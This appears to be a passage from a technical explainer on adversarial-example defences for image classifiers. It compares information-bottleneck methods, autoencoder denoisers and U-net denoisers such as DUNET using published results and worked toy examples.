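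Detail is lost as much because of the loss function as because of the bottleneck's width. Suppose the code is limited in bits instead of in how many numbers it contains. For independent Gaussian coordinates under squared error, the best code discards every coordinate whose variance is below some threshold and uses ½ log₂(variance/threshold) bits for each of the others. With a threshold of 1, it uses 1.58 bits for the first coordinate, 1 bit for the second and none for the third. The information bottleneck would use a single bit for the sign of the third coordinate and retain the whole label. Even this code would not stop the attack, because pushing the third coordinate across zero flips the bit.

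In this example, retaining each bit about the label requires retaining exactly one bit about the input, so a code that retains t bits of label information scores t − βt. The best choice is therefore to retain nothing if β is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) proves more generally that when the input fully determines the label, as in many classification tasks, varying β does not trace out the trade-off between compression and prediction.

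Real denoisers are nonlinear and can sometimes do better than linear ones. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) describes data with a hidden direction that nonlinear autoencoders can find but linear ones miss. However, the reconstruction loss doesn't include the label, so training doesn't ensure that they find the structure the classifier uses.

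### Where the blur comes from

In a convolutional autoencoder, the lost detail usually appears as blur, partly because the resolution drops. Halving the width and height of a greyscale image turns each 2 × 2 block of pixels into a single position. Four channels at that position can record the block exactly, but fewer generally lose some information. *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the original U-net doubles the number of channels at each downsampling step. Each step also cuts the number of positions to a quarter, so the total number of values halves. After four steps, a layer contains a sixteenth as many values as the layer before the first step.

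The shape of the middle layer matters as well as its size. Manakov, Rohm and Tresp (2019), in *Walking the Tightrope*, found that increasing its height and width drastically reduced the reconstruction error on new images, while the number of channels mattered less. They recommend large feature maps for compressing images and small ones for detecting unusual images by their reconstruction error. This complicates the design of a defence like MagNet, which uses autoencoders both to repair images and to detect attacks.

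A convolutional code also describes each small region separately with the same filters, so it cannot use patterns across the whole image as freely as the linear autoencoder above. *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* warns that counting the main directions of variation in whole images can therefore severely underestimate how large a convolutional code must be.

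The decoder also adds blur. If several images share a code, it has to produce the same output for all of them. Under squared error, the best output is again an average, as Malamud, Xu and Didisheim (2022) note in *Benign Autoencoders*. Here it is the average of all the images with that code. For example, two images of fabric might have the same black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, but with the pattern shifted one pixel to the right in the second image. If the two images share a code and are equally common, the best output is a uniform grey. Noise in the input causes similar averaging, but a narrow code causes it even when the input is clean.

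Liao and colleagues trained with absolute error instead of squared error, so the best output at each pixel is the median of the plausible values rather than their average. A median can preserve a sharp edge that an average would blur, but it still erases any mark that appears in fewer than half of the images sharing a code.

*Image as First-Order Norm+Linear Autoregression* (2023) indicates how large these errors can be. Its networks compress an image to a single list of numbers and then rebuild it. With 64 numbers, the images lost a lot of detail. With more than 3,072, reconstruction quality was reasonably good, at 25.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13 out of 255 per value. Many ImageNet attacks change each value by at most 4. The comparison is rough, because attacks target the classifier's weak points and reconstruction errors don't, but it shows that a denoiser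 with a narrow bottleneck can alter an image far more than the attack did. Making the encoder 13 times larger improved quality only from 24.4 to 26.1 decibels.

Blur harms a classifier if it relies on fine detail. In photographs, the directions of largest variance are mostly broad changes in brightness and colour, while those of least variance are mostly fine texture and edges. Balestriero and LeCun got 55% accuracy from the directions of least variance, which shows that fine detail can contain considerable evidence about the label. Li and colleagues report that on harder datasets a bottleneck blurred the denoised images and significantly lowered clean accuracy, though they give no figures. They add that this limits how well the defence can work against attacks. Even if the denoiser removed a perturbation completely, the classifier would still receive a blurred image.

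### A narrow layer is not a limit on information

Strictly speaking, a layer with fewer neurons is not necessarily an information bottleneck in Tishby and colleagues' sense, since reducing the number of neurons does not limit information. With unlimited precision, one neuron could store an entire photograph, because a single number can store two others by alternating their digits. For example, 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324.

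*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves a general version of this. If the inputs vary continuously and the network uses common smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that this holds even when deeper layers have fewer neurons, because a network without internal randomness can store information in arbitrarily fine variations of its outputs.

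On a finite collection of images, the mutual information is finite but equally unhelpful. If every image gets a different code, it equals the logarithm of the number of images. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, that is 15.9 bits, whether the layer has ten neurons or ten thousand. ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, is a partial exception because it can discard information by giving many inputs the same output. Even then, Amjad and Geiger show that the mutual information can change only in jumps as the weights change, so it gives gradient-based training no useful gradient.

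Real computers have limited precision, which caps the information a layer can hold. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a layer of d neurons that can each take m values contains at most d log₂ m bits. Gu and Rigazio's code has 128 numbers, so at 32 bits each it can hold at most 4,096 bits. That is more than a thousand times what the label requires, and it leaves ample room for an adversarial perturbation.

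Some earlier studies reported that mutual information falls as deterministic networks train. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that these results depended on the size of the bins used to group each neuron's outputs. The measurements really tracked how closely the codes of images from the same class clustered.

Liao and colleagues wrote only that the bottleneck "may constrain" the passage of fine-scale information, and they did not measure mutual information. Their explanation is still plausible, because training by gradients tends to produce smooth codes, in which similar codes represent similar images, and smooth codes cannot use tricks like alternating digits. Such a denoiser is limited by the detail its decoder can recover in practice, which reconstruction error measures directly. The same caution applies to *T-ADD* (2025), which uses the information bottleneck to interpret how its defence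 works. In that defence, one network cleans attacked signals before another estimates where they came from.

Even low mutual information would not guarantee robustness, because it does not depend on the distance between codes. In one of Amjad and Geiger's examples, inputs of class A have a first number between 0 and ½ and a second close to 0, while inputs of class B have a first number close to 0 and a second between ½ and 1. A network that outputs only the second number leaves a wide gap between the classes. One that adds the two numbers leaves almost no gap, so a small perturbation to an input can move its code into the other class's range. The information bottleneck objective has the same value for both networks.

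*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar limitation of the standard measure of compression, using MNIST classifiers trained under fast gradient sign attacks with limits from 0.01 to 1.0. The strongest attacks badly disrupted learning, but the measure hardly differed between weak and strong attacks.

### Limiting information with noise

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the principle usable in neural networks by adding noise to the code. For each of the K numbers in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network draws the actual value at random from the corresponding bell curve. Fine variations such as alternating digits then disappear in the noise. The network minimises

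E[ −log q(y|z) ] + β KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

Here p(z|x) is the distribution of codes z for image x, and q(y|z) is the probability that a small classifier assigns to the correct label y from the code z. The reference distribution r(z) is the same for all images and consists of independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(z|x) and r(z).

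Each part of the loss bounds one of the two quantities in the original objective:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log q(y|z) ]

I(Z;X) ≤ E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ]

The data fix H(Y), the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the image, so better classification raises the guaranteed minimum of label information in the code. A smaller KL term lowers the maximum amount of information that the code can contain about the image. For one number in the code, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the term is zero and the number contains no information about the image. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.1, the term is 3.3 bits. A larger β means more compression here, the reverse of Tishby and colleagues' convention.

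On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues placed a noisy layer of 1,024 numbers on top of features from an existing network, Inception ResNet v2. With β = 0, the code carried over 10,000 bits about each image and accuracy was 78.87%. With β = 0.01, it carried about 45 bits and accuracy was 80.12%, although the layer was just as wide. On MNIST, however, the error rose sharply once the code carried less than 3.3 bits, which is too few to tell ten digits apart.

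They also attacked 30 ImageNet pictures with Carlini and Wagner's method, trying to turn each one into a soccer ball.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacks that produced "soccer ball" | Average Euclidean length of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Inception ResNet v2 | 80.4% | 30 of 30 | 14.43 |
| Its features with an ordinary 1,024-number layer | 78.75% | 30 of 30 | 6.45 |
| Its features with a noisy 1,024-number layer, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | 17 of 30 | 43.27 |

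The noisy layer forced the attacker to make much larger changes, but all 30 attacks on it produced a wrong label, so robust accuracy on these pictures was zero by the usual measure. In 13 of the attacks, the wrong label was not the one the attacker wanted.

Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) later tested such models more rigorously in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They first reproduced large gains on MNIST under the one-step fast gradient sign attack. The gains persisted even at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image solid grey. No classifier should then beat the 10% accuracy of guessing. The models did, which meant that their gradients were not guiding the attack to perturbations that would have fooled them, a problem known as gradient obfuscation.

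Korshunova and colleagues then used 40-step projected gradient descent at a limit of 0.2. Robust accuracy fell to zero as they restarted the attack from more random points. On CIFAR-10, they tested the conditional entropy bottleneck, a related method with a tighter bound, against a combination of strong attacks at 8/255. The best model reached 15.8% robust accuracy, and results varied widely with the random starting weights. Ordinary networks scored zero, so some protection may be real, but the team concluded that information bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence.

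One reason may be that training does not find the solution the objective favours. In a toy problem from Korshunova and colleagues, a classifier receives two numbers. The sign of the first always matches the label, and its size goes up to 10. The sign of the second matches the label 90% of the time, and its size never exceeds 1. The objective favours a bottleneck that keeps only the sign of the first, which an attacker can rarely flip with small changes. But the trained network used both numbers, and an attacker could fool it by changing the second by 1.

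These models are classifiers trained with labels, so unlike an input denoiser, they do not protect an existing classifier. The closest equivalent for a denoiser is the β-VAE, an autoencoder that has the same noise and KL penalty, but its loss compares images. Korshunova and colleagues cite one study that found a β-VAE more robust at larger β and another that disputed this using different measures.

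In *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) derive a tighter bound for training and report significantly better robustness than earlier information-bottleneck models. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) reports gains under both wrong training labels and adversarial attacks. It also proves that denoising before applying the bottleneck is suboptimal, but this result concerns errors in the labels and has little bearing on denoising images.

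*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still treats adversarial training as the strongest baseline. It uses the bottleneck to study the loss of clean accuracy that such training causes. This seems a more realistic role for the principle than serving as a complete defence.

### Experiments that vary the size of the code

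Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, compressed MNIST digits into codes of 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 331 numbers. For each size, they trained a simple autoencoder, discarded its decoder and trained a new classifier on the code. They also tested a denoising autoencoder whose narrowest layer had 64 numbers. They trained it on clean and attacked digits and placed it in front of the original classifier.

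The attacker did not know about either defence. In some tests it knew the design of the original classifier, and in others it used a different design. The fast gradient sign attacks limited the change to each pixel, with limits from 0 to 0.5. The fast gradient attacks, which follow the gradient without taking signs, limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with limits from 0 to 3.5. The table gives accuracy averaged over each range.

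| Attack | Attacker knows the classifier's design | No defence | Best plain code | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Yes | 13.8% | 51.1% (40 numbers) | 95.6% |
| Fast gradient | Yes | 27.8% | 76.8% (80 numbers) | 85.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | No | 18.5% | 48.6% (60 numbers) | 78.4% |
| Fast gradient | No | 31.1% | 60.5% (40 numbers) | 69.1% |

The best code size was always in the middle of the range. Sahay and colleagues explain that smaller codes lose relevant features and larger ones retain too much noise. Within the middle range, size mattered little. When the attacker knew the classifier's design and used the fast gradient attack, codes of 40, 60 and 80 numbers scored between 76.0% and 76.8%, and only the 20-number code did clearly worse, at 69.1%.

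The denoising autoencoder did better in every row, although its narrowest layer was about the same size as the best plain codes. It also had more layers, which may explain some of the difference, but training on attacked images probably explains most of it. Feeding its output into a plain code raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points under the fast gradient sign attacks and slightly lowered it under the others.

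Other experiments also found that narrowing helps only up to a point. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) tested MNIST codes of 16 to 128 numbers. Ordinary classifiers became less robust as the code grew, but the trend was weaker or unclear for classifiers that also model how the images arise. In *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023), one device computes a code and sends it to another, and the attacker alters the code on the way. Reducing the code to 12 channels made attacks less successful, but reducing it to 3 brought no further benefit and lowered clean accuracy to 70.01%.

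Ignoring the label may also have an advantage. *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020) suggests that attackers exploit features related to the classes, and that an autoencoder may be less sensitive to the attack because it learns its features without labels. In the paper's experiments, giving the autoencoder more influence when training it together with a classifier appeared to increase robustness. But attaching an autoencoder to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier reduced accuracy under attack. The four-number example suggests a limit to this argument: a code that ignores the label is insensitive to an attack on the label's direction only if it drops that direction altogether.

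Sahay and colleagues' table reports gains only against attackers who did not know about the code. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) includes a test against an attacker who did know, using CIFAR-10 and an autoencoder that keeps only 50 of the 500 channels in its middle layer active for any one input. Accuracy was 91.33% on clean images and 0.06% under this white-box attack.

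## What do the lateral connections of a U-net denoiser change?

A U-net denoiser still has a narrow middle layer, but its lateral connections copy encoder features to decoder layers of the same resolution. Fine detail can bypass the narrow code, so the label information in that code no longer limits the label information in the output. Only the weaker limit I(Y;X̂) ≤ I(Y;X′) remains, where Y is the label, X̂ is the output and X′ is the input. The denoiser can pass on all the label information in its input, but also the entire adversarial perturbation.

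### An image's path through DUNET

Liao and colleagues called their U-net denoiser DUNET. It takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, the size that Inception v3 expects, with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers in all. An attacked image x′ goes through five stages:

1. The first encoder block turns the image into 64 feature maps at full resolution.
2. Four more encoder blocks each halve the width and height, to 150, 75, 38 and finally 19. The last block produces 256 maps of 19 × 19. These hold 92,416 numbers, about a third as many as the input.
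3. Four decoder blocks bring the resolution back up. Each one enlarges the maps it receives, stacks them with the encoder's maps of the same resolution and applies convolutions to the whole stack.
4. A 1 × 1 convolution, which works on one pixel position at a time, merges the features there into three numbers. These are the estimated noise n̂ in the red, green and blue values.
5. DUNET subtracts the estimate from its input, which gives the denoised image x̂ = x′ − n̂.

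If an attacker has raised a red value from 120 to 124 and DUNET estimates the noise at 3, the output is 121.

The lateral connection at full resolution carries 64 × 299 × 299 (about 5.7 million) numbers, 21 times as many as the image contains. This is more than enough to carry the whole image, so any filtering has to come from the convolutions after it, whose weights depend on training. The architecture can also be trained with different losses. TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise*, the code that Liao and colleagues released, has one training program for a loss on pixels and another for a loss based on the target classifier's responses.

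### Where the parts came from

Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed the original *U-Net* for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image, for example as cell or background. A network needs a wide view to recognise a region and fine detail to place its border. The U-Net's encoder provides the wide view, and its lateral connections carry the fine detail to the decoder.

Rasmus, Berglund and colleagues (2015) introduced the ladder network in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* to train classifiers with few labelled examples. They added noise to every layer of an encoder and trained a decoder, joined to the encoder by lateral connections, to recover the clean features at each level. Because of these connections, the upper layers did not have to store every detail for the decoder and could represent more abstract features.

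Their decoder combined its two sources of information with a formula:

ẑ = μ(u) + v(u) · (z̃ − μ(u))

Here z̃ is a noisy feature from the lateral connection, and u is the signal from the decoder layer above. The decoder uses u to compute a prediction of the feature's value, μ(u), and the weight given to the noisy version, v(u). The output is the prediction alone when v(u) is 0 and the unchanged noisy feature when v(u) is 1. DUNET does not have this formula built in, but its convolutions can learn something similar.

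The subtraction at the end comes from DnCNN rather than from U-Net. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues presented DnCNN in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser* (2017) as a network that predicts the noise in a photograph instead of the clean photograph. They reasoned that a slightly noisy image is already close to the clean one, so the small difference is easier to learn than the whole picture. DnCNN keeps full resolution in every layer and needs no lateral connections. The original U-Net has lateral connections but no subtraction, so a designer can use either feature without the other.

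### Two changes made at once

Lateral connections and a residual output both help a denoiser preserve clean images. Lateral connections give the decoder fine features to build its output from. A residual output adds a shortcut from the input to the output, so the network can leave an image unchanged by predicting zero everywhere. Without this shortcut, a denoising autoencoder has to rebuild every pixel even when the image is clean.

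When it has learned little, a residual denoiser returns its input with the attack intact, whereas an autoencoder produces a poor picture.

Liao and colleagues introduced the lateral connections and a shortcut from input to output together. Their baseline autoencoder has no such shortcut and reconstructs the whole image. Its pixel error, averaged over clean images and eight attacks, was 0.036 on their scale. Leaving every image unchanged would have given an error of 0.028, which a network with the shortcut could match by learning to predict zero noise. On clean images alone, the autoencoder's error was also 0.036, while predicting zero noise would have given no error.

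The comparison of the autoencoder with DUNET therefore measures the combined effect of the lateral connections and the shortcut. The supplementary results include a third, unexplained denoiser, with an average error of 0.019 against DUNET's 0.016. It is labelled "DUNET" there, while the main DUNET is labelled "DAUNET". The third denoiser may be a U-net without the shortcut. If so, the lateral connections account for about four fifths of the reduction in pixel error, but this is only a guess from the numbers.

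An autoencoder with a shortcut from input to output would have been a useful extra baseline. Its narrow layer would limit only the correction, so clean detail would survive wherever the correction left the picture unchanged. But the decoder would have to reconstruct the noise in 268,203 values from a much smaller code, and it might produce only a smooth approximation. Lateral connections may therefore help to remove noise as well as preserve detail, because they give the decoder the exact location of the fine noise.

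DUNET did not fully learn to leave clean images unchanged, even though its design made this easy to learn. Its pixel error on clean images was 0.0150, whereas predicting zero change would have given an error of zero. Under the mildest of the eight attacks, DUNET reduced the error only from 0.0143 to 0.0136. It reduced the error much more under strong attacks, where there was more noise to remove.

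### Four numbers without a narrow code

The earlier example of four independent numbers, with variances 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, shows what changes when a denoiser has no narrow layer. The label is still the sign of the third number, and the attacker can still change each number by up to 0.5. Now suppose the denoiser can keep all four numbers and is trained on random noise of variance s.

The best linear denoiser multiplies each noisy number by some factor k. For a number with variance v, the expected squared error is

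(1 − k)² v + k² s

The first term is the damage from shrinking the clean value, and the second is the noise that remains. The total is smallest at k = v/(v + s). With s = 0.1, this gives:

| Number | Variance | Factor k | What remains of a change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Second | 4 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Third | 1 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The denoiser shrinks both the clean value of the third number and an attack on it to 91% of their original size, so the attacked number has the same sign as it would without a denoiser. A classifier that uses only this sign still scores 100% on clean inputs and 62% under attack.

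The worse classifier from the earlier example uses the sign of the sum of the third and fourth numbers. The denoiser helps it a little by shrinking the irrelevant fourth number more than the third.

| Denoiser in front of the worse classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 37% |
| No narrow layer, training noise of variance 0.1 | 88% | 40% |
| No narrow layer, training noise of variance 1 | 94% | 49% |
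| Three-number code | 100% | 62% |

Without the narrow layer, the amount of noise removed depends on the statistics the denoiser has learned, which here are the variances of the data and the training noise. Stronger training noise makes the denoiser suppress faint directions more, but never completely. If the label had depended on the fourth number instead, the wider denoiser would have kept its sign, while the narrow code would have destroyed it.

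Real image features are not independent, and this gives a denoiser more to work with. Suppose that the third number is mostly predictable from the first:

x₃ = x₁/√10 + e

where e is independent of x₁ and has variance 0.1, so the third number's total variance is still 1. With training noise of variance 0.1 on both numbers, the best denoiser predicts the third number from the first and then moves about half of the way (52%) from that prediction to the observed value. This is the ladder network's formula with v = 0.52. An attack on the third number alone now keeps about half of its size, and the accuracy of the classifier that uses only the third number rises from 62% to 78%. If the attacker also changes the first number, accuracy is 73%.

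This protection lowers clean accuracy from 100% to 95%, because the denoiser sometimes replaces an unusual but genuine value with one of the opposite sign. A U-net can make a similar tradeoff in an image by using the coarse content from its narrow layer to check whether the fine detail from a lateral connection is plausible.

### Fine detail and fine noise take the same route

The signs in a fast gradient sign attack often vary from pixel to pixel. Suppose they are independent and an encoder only averages neighbouring pixels. Each position in a 19 × 19 map covers roughly 16 × 16 = 256 pixels of the input, and the average of 256 random changes of size ε is typically about ε/16. With ε = 4/255, only a quarter of one 8-bit step would remain. The lateral connection at full resolution does not average pixels in this way.

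This exaggerates the difference, since trained encoders do more than take averages and real attacks have some structure. But it explains why the lateral connections can both help and harm. Averaging removes the texture of fur and fabric along with the noise, and a connection that restores the texture can also restore the noise.

An experiment from ordinary image denoising, with no adversarial attacks, shows both effects. In *Denoising of Two-Phase Optically Sectioned Structured Illumination Reconstructions Using Encoder-Decoder Networks*, Davis, Shen and colleagues (2025) denoised pictures of bubbles in boiling liquid, lit with striped light. Reconstructing a picture from only two exposures leaves stripes or uneven brightness. They added such flaws, taken from real pictures, to 35,000 artificial bubble images, then trained a denoising autoencoder and a U-net on 28,000 of them.

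On the remaining images, the autoencoder reached 22.8 decibels for both kinds of reconstruction, and the U-net reached 51.9 and 54.7. These correspond to typical errors of about 18 out of 255 for the autoencoder and less than 1 for the U-net. Both networks output the image itself, so a residual output cannot explain the gap. The U-net also had an extra downsampling stage and batch normalisation, which rescales features during training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the lateral connections.

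The ranking was less clear on real pictures, which Davis and colleagues had to judge by eye because no clean versions existed. The autoencoder removed the stripes more thoroughly but blurred the bubbles' edges. The U-net kept the edges and handled uneven brightness better. Davis and colleagues concluded that the U-net suits flaws that overlap little with fine structure. Adversarial noise is often fine and pixel-sized, so it seems more like the stripes, but their study does not establish how a U-net handles an attack.

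### Carrying information or easing training

Lateral connections could also help by making a deep network easier to train, because they give gradients a short route back to the early layers. In *Let the Pixels Through*, Lei, Wu and Chu (2026) tested this explanation in image generation. They trained diffusion models, which generate pictures by repeatedly denoising pure noise, on ImageNet for 200,000 steps each. The models were 12-layer transformers, whereas DUNET is convolutional. They scored the models by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

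| Lateral connections | FID |
|---|---|
| From encoder layers to the matching decoder layers | 52.1 |
| The same, with gradients blocked in the connections | 50.1 |
| From the network's input features straight to the decoder layers | 47.8 |
| From the input features, compressed first | 54.1 |
| From the input features, through a learned gate | 36.2 |

In the second version, features still flowed forward through the connections, but the encoder received gradients only through the main path. This did not lower the score. Connections straight from the input scored even higher, although they bypassed the encoder. Lei and colleagues concluded that the connections serve mainly to carry detail from the input to the deeper layers. They found training problems in larger models, but better starting weights resolved them.

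Narrowing the lateral connections made the pictures worse. Compressing the lateral features to block an attack can therefore also remove detail that the decoder needs. However, image quality is only an indirect guide, because a classifier may not need all the detail that makes a picture look realistic.

### Noise in the connections

Designers can also add noise to the lateral features without narrowing them. In *Implicit Fuzzification via Bounded Noise Injection for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every lateral feature of a U-net for outlining tumours, glands and thyroid tissue. They scored the network by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area.

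The noise raised the average score over three runs from 63.1% to 64.1% on breast ultrasound, from 88.2% to 88.6% on gland images and from 72.8% to 74.7% on thyroid ultrasound. The breast result is weak evidence, because the plain U-net's scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs. The thyroid gain is more convincing, because the standard deviations were about 0.6 points or less.

The effect of the noise depended on where it was added. In a separate comparison, U-nets with noise in the lateral connections scored 0.5 to 4.2 points higher than those with noise in the encoder, which did worse than the plain U-net on all three datasets. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the fine boundary detail in the lateral connections, much of which downsampling has removed from the encoder's deeper features. With noise there, the decoder has to learn not to depend on tiny variations in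 that detail.

They support this with a bound. If no lateral feature changes by more than δ, the decoder's output changes by at most Lδ, where L measures the decoder's sensitivity. The bound holds for any decoder with that sensitivity, whether or not it was trained with noise, and it does not show that training with noise makes L small. Tang and colleagues tested no adversarial attacks. A U-net that tolerates random changes to its lateral features may still be sensitive to changes chosen by an attacker.

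### Letting the rest of the network decide

Of the connection designs that Lei and colleagues tested, the best used a gate that adjusts the lateral features according to what the main path has worked out:

gated features = W₁(W₂h ⊙ SiLU(W₃z))

Here h is the feature vector from the lateral connection, z is the feature vector from the main path, W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the main path can switch off parts of the lateral signal. The gate resembles v(u) in the ladder network, where the upper layers also control how much of a noisy feature gets through.

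The gate described above expands both lists before multiplying them. A simpler version that multiplied h by SiLU(z) directly scored 57.1, which is worse than having no gate. The full gate also helped connections between matching encoder and decoder layers, which scored 41.2 with it, compared with 52.1 for the ordinary version. Its benefit therefore did not depend on connecting the input directly to the decoder.

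Lei and colleagues attribute the gate's success to the range of noise levels in diffusion. An input with little noise is a reliable source of detail that the network should use, but the network should rely more on its main path when there is a lot of noise. A fixed mixture cannot suit both cases.

A U-net denoiser used as a defence would have a problem that a diffusion model does not. A perturbation of 4/255 is small in pixel terms, so a gate trained on random noise would probably treat the image as nearly clean and let its fine detail through, including the attack. To close when an attack is present, the gate would have to detect the attack's pattern as well as its strength.

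## What happened when the two designs were tested side by side?

Liao and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder and DUNET on the same attacked photographs and tested each in front of the Inception v3 classifier. DUNET did far less damage to clean images and worked better against attacks transferred from another model. The autoencoder worked much better against oblivious attacks, which the attacker computes on Inception v3 without knowing about the denoiser, even though it reproduced the clean images less faithfully.

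### Training and test images

Liao and colleagues built the training set from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each category. They attacked each photograph in seven ways, which gave 210,000 images. Four of the attacks took a single fast gradient sign step, one each against Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2, ResNet-50 and all three models together. The other three attacked the three models together in two, four or eight smaller steps. Each image's perturbation limit was a random whole number from 1 to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Both denoisers learned to minimise the absolute pixel difference between their output and the clean photograph.

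The seven attacks account for all 210,000 images, so the denoisers apparently never trained on clean images. This may be why DUNET did not learn to leave them unchanged.

The test used 10,000 other photographs, with perturbation limits of 4 and 16. Liao and colleagues generated the oblivious attacks with one step against Inception v3 or four steps against the three classifiers together. They generated the transferred attacks with one or four steps against Inception v4, which they had kept out of training. Each figure below for attacked images averages the one-step and four-step results.

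### Accuracy on clean and attacked images

| Test images | No denoiser | Autoencoder | DUNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| Oblivious, limit 4 | 14.5% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Oblivious, limit 16 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 13.8% |
| Transferred, limit 4 | 61.2% | 55.9% | 67.5% |
| Transferred, limit 16 | 41.0% | 48.8% | 55.7% |

The autoencoder lowered clean accuracy by 18.4 percentage points and DUNET by 1.4. Under small transferred attacks, the autoencoder was worse than no defence because it damaged the pictures more than the attack did. Under small oblivious attacks, the autoencoder was 31.4 points ahead of DUNET.

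If a system receives a mix of clean images and images with small oblivious attacks, the autoencoder gives more correct answers than DUNET only when more than about 35% of the images are attacked. For large oblivious attacks, the threshold is about 43%. Few real systems face attacks that often, so the autoencoder's advantage would matter mainly where mistakes on attacked images are especially harmful.

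Dividing each accuracy by the same system's clean accuracy separates the harm done by the attack from the harm done by the denoiser.

| Test images | No denoiser | Autoencoder | DUNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, limit 4 | 19% | 88% | 27% |
| Oblivious, limit 16 | 19% | 63% | 18% |
| Transferred, limit 4 | 80% | 96% | 90% |
| Transferred, limit 16 | 53% | 84% | 74% |

The autoencoder keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy than DUNET does in every row. Its actual accuracy is still lower than DUNET's under transferred attacks, because it damages clean images. A high share does not by itself make a denoiser useful, since one that turned every image grey would keep 100% of its clean accuracy.

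DUNET's gain also varied by attack method, as Liao and colleagues report in their supplementary material. At a limit of 4, DUNET raised accuracy from 21.6% to 31.0% under the one-step oblivious attack, but only from 7.4% to 8.9% under the four-step one. Most of its small average gain therefore came from the weaker attack. The autoencoder scored about the same under both attacks, at 51.0% and 51.8%.

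### A smaller pixel error and more mistakes

The pixel error is the average absolute difference between the image that reaches the classifier and the clean original.

| Test images | No denoiser | Autoencoder | DUNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.0360 | 0.0150 |
| Oblivious, limit 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0359 | 0.0140 |
| Oblivious, limit 16 | 0.0437 | 0.0360 | 0.0164 |
| Transferred, limit 4 | 0.0176 | 0.0360 | 0.0140 |
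| Transferred, limit 16 | 0.0451 | 0.0369 | 0.0181 |

The autoencoder's error stays near 0.036 whether or not the input is attacked, so nearly all of it must come from rebuilding the picture. That error is twice what a small attack causes on its own. DUNET's error is less than half the autoencoder's in every row of the table.

Pixel error is a poor guide to accuracy. Under large oblivious attacks, DUNET removed 62% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder removed only 18% of the error but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

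The errors appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, because the one-step attack at a limit of 16 causes an error of 0.0613, just under 16/255. At a limit of 4, the same attack causes an error of 0.0209, which is more than the 4/255 (0.0157) that the limit should allow. Either the small attacks were somewhat larger than stated, or another step, such as rounding, added to the error.

Pixel error and accuracy don't match partly because a small perturbation can do as much harm as a large one. Without a denoiser, Inception v3 does as badly at a limit of 4 as at 16. A denoiser could therefore remove three quarters of the pixel error from a large perturbation and still barely improve accuracy if the remainder pointed in the same direction. Even smaller remainders can do harm, since Kurakin and colleagues halved Inception v3's accuracy with a one-step attack limited to 2.

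### Error amplification

To see what happened to the leftover noise, Liao and colleagues followed it through the layers of Inception v3. They measured the relative change at each layer l:

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l(x) is the list of responses in layer l to the clean image x, and x_p is an altered version of x. The bars stand for the overall size of a list. An E_l of 0.1 means the alteration changed the layer's responses by a tenth of their overall size.

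Liao and colleagues averaged this measure over 30 randomly chosen images, using four-step attacks with a limit of 16. They also measured images with Gaussian noise and the attacked images after DUNET had denoised them. DUNET removed much of the perturbation from the pixels, but the remainder grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the level of the undefended attack and far above that of random noise. They called this growth the error amplification effect.

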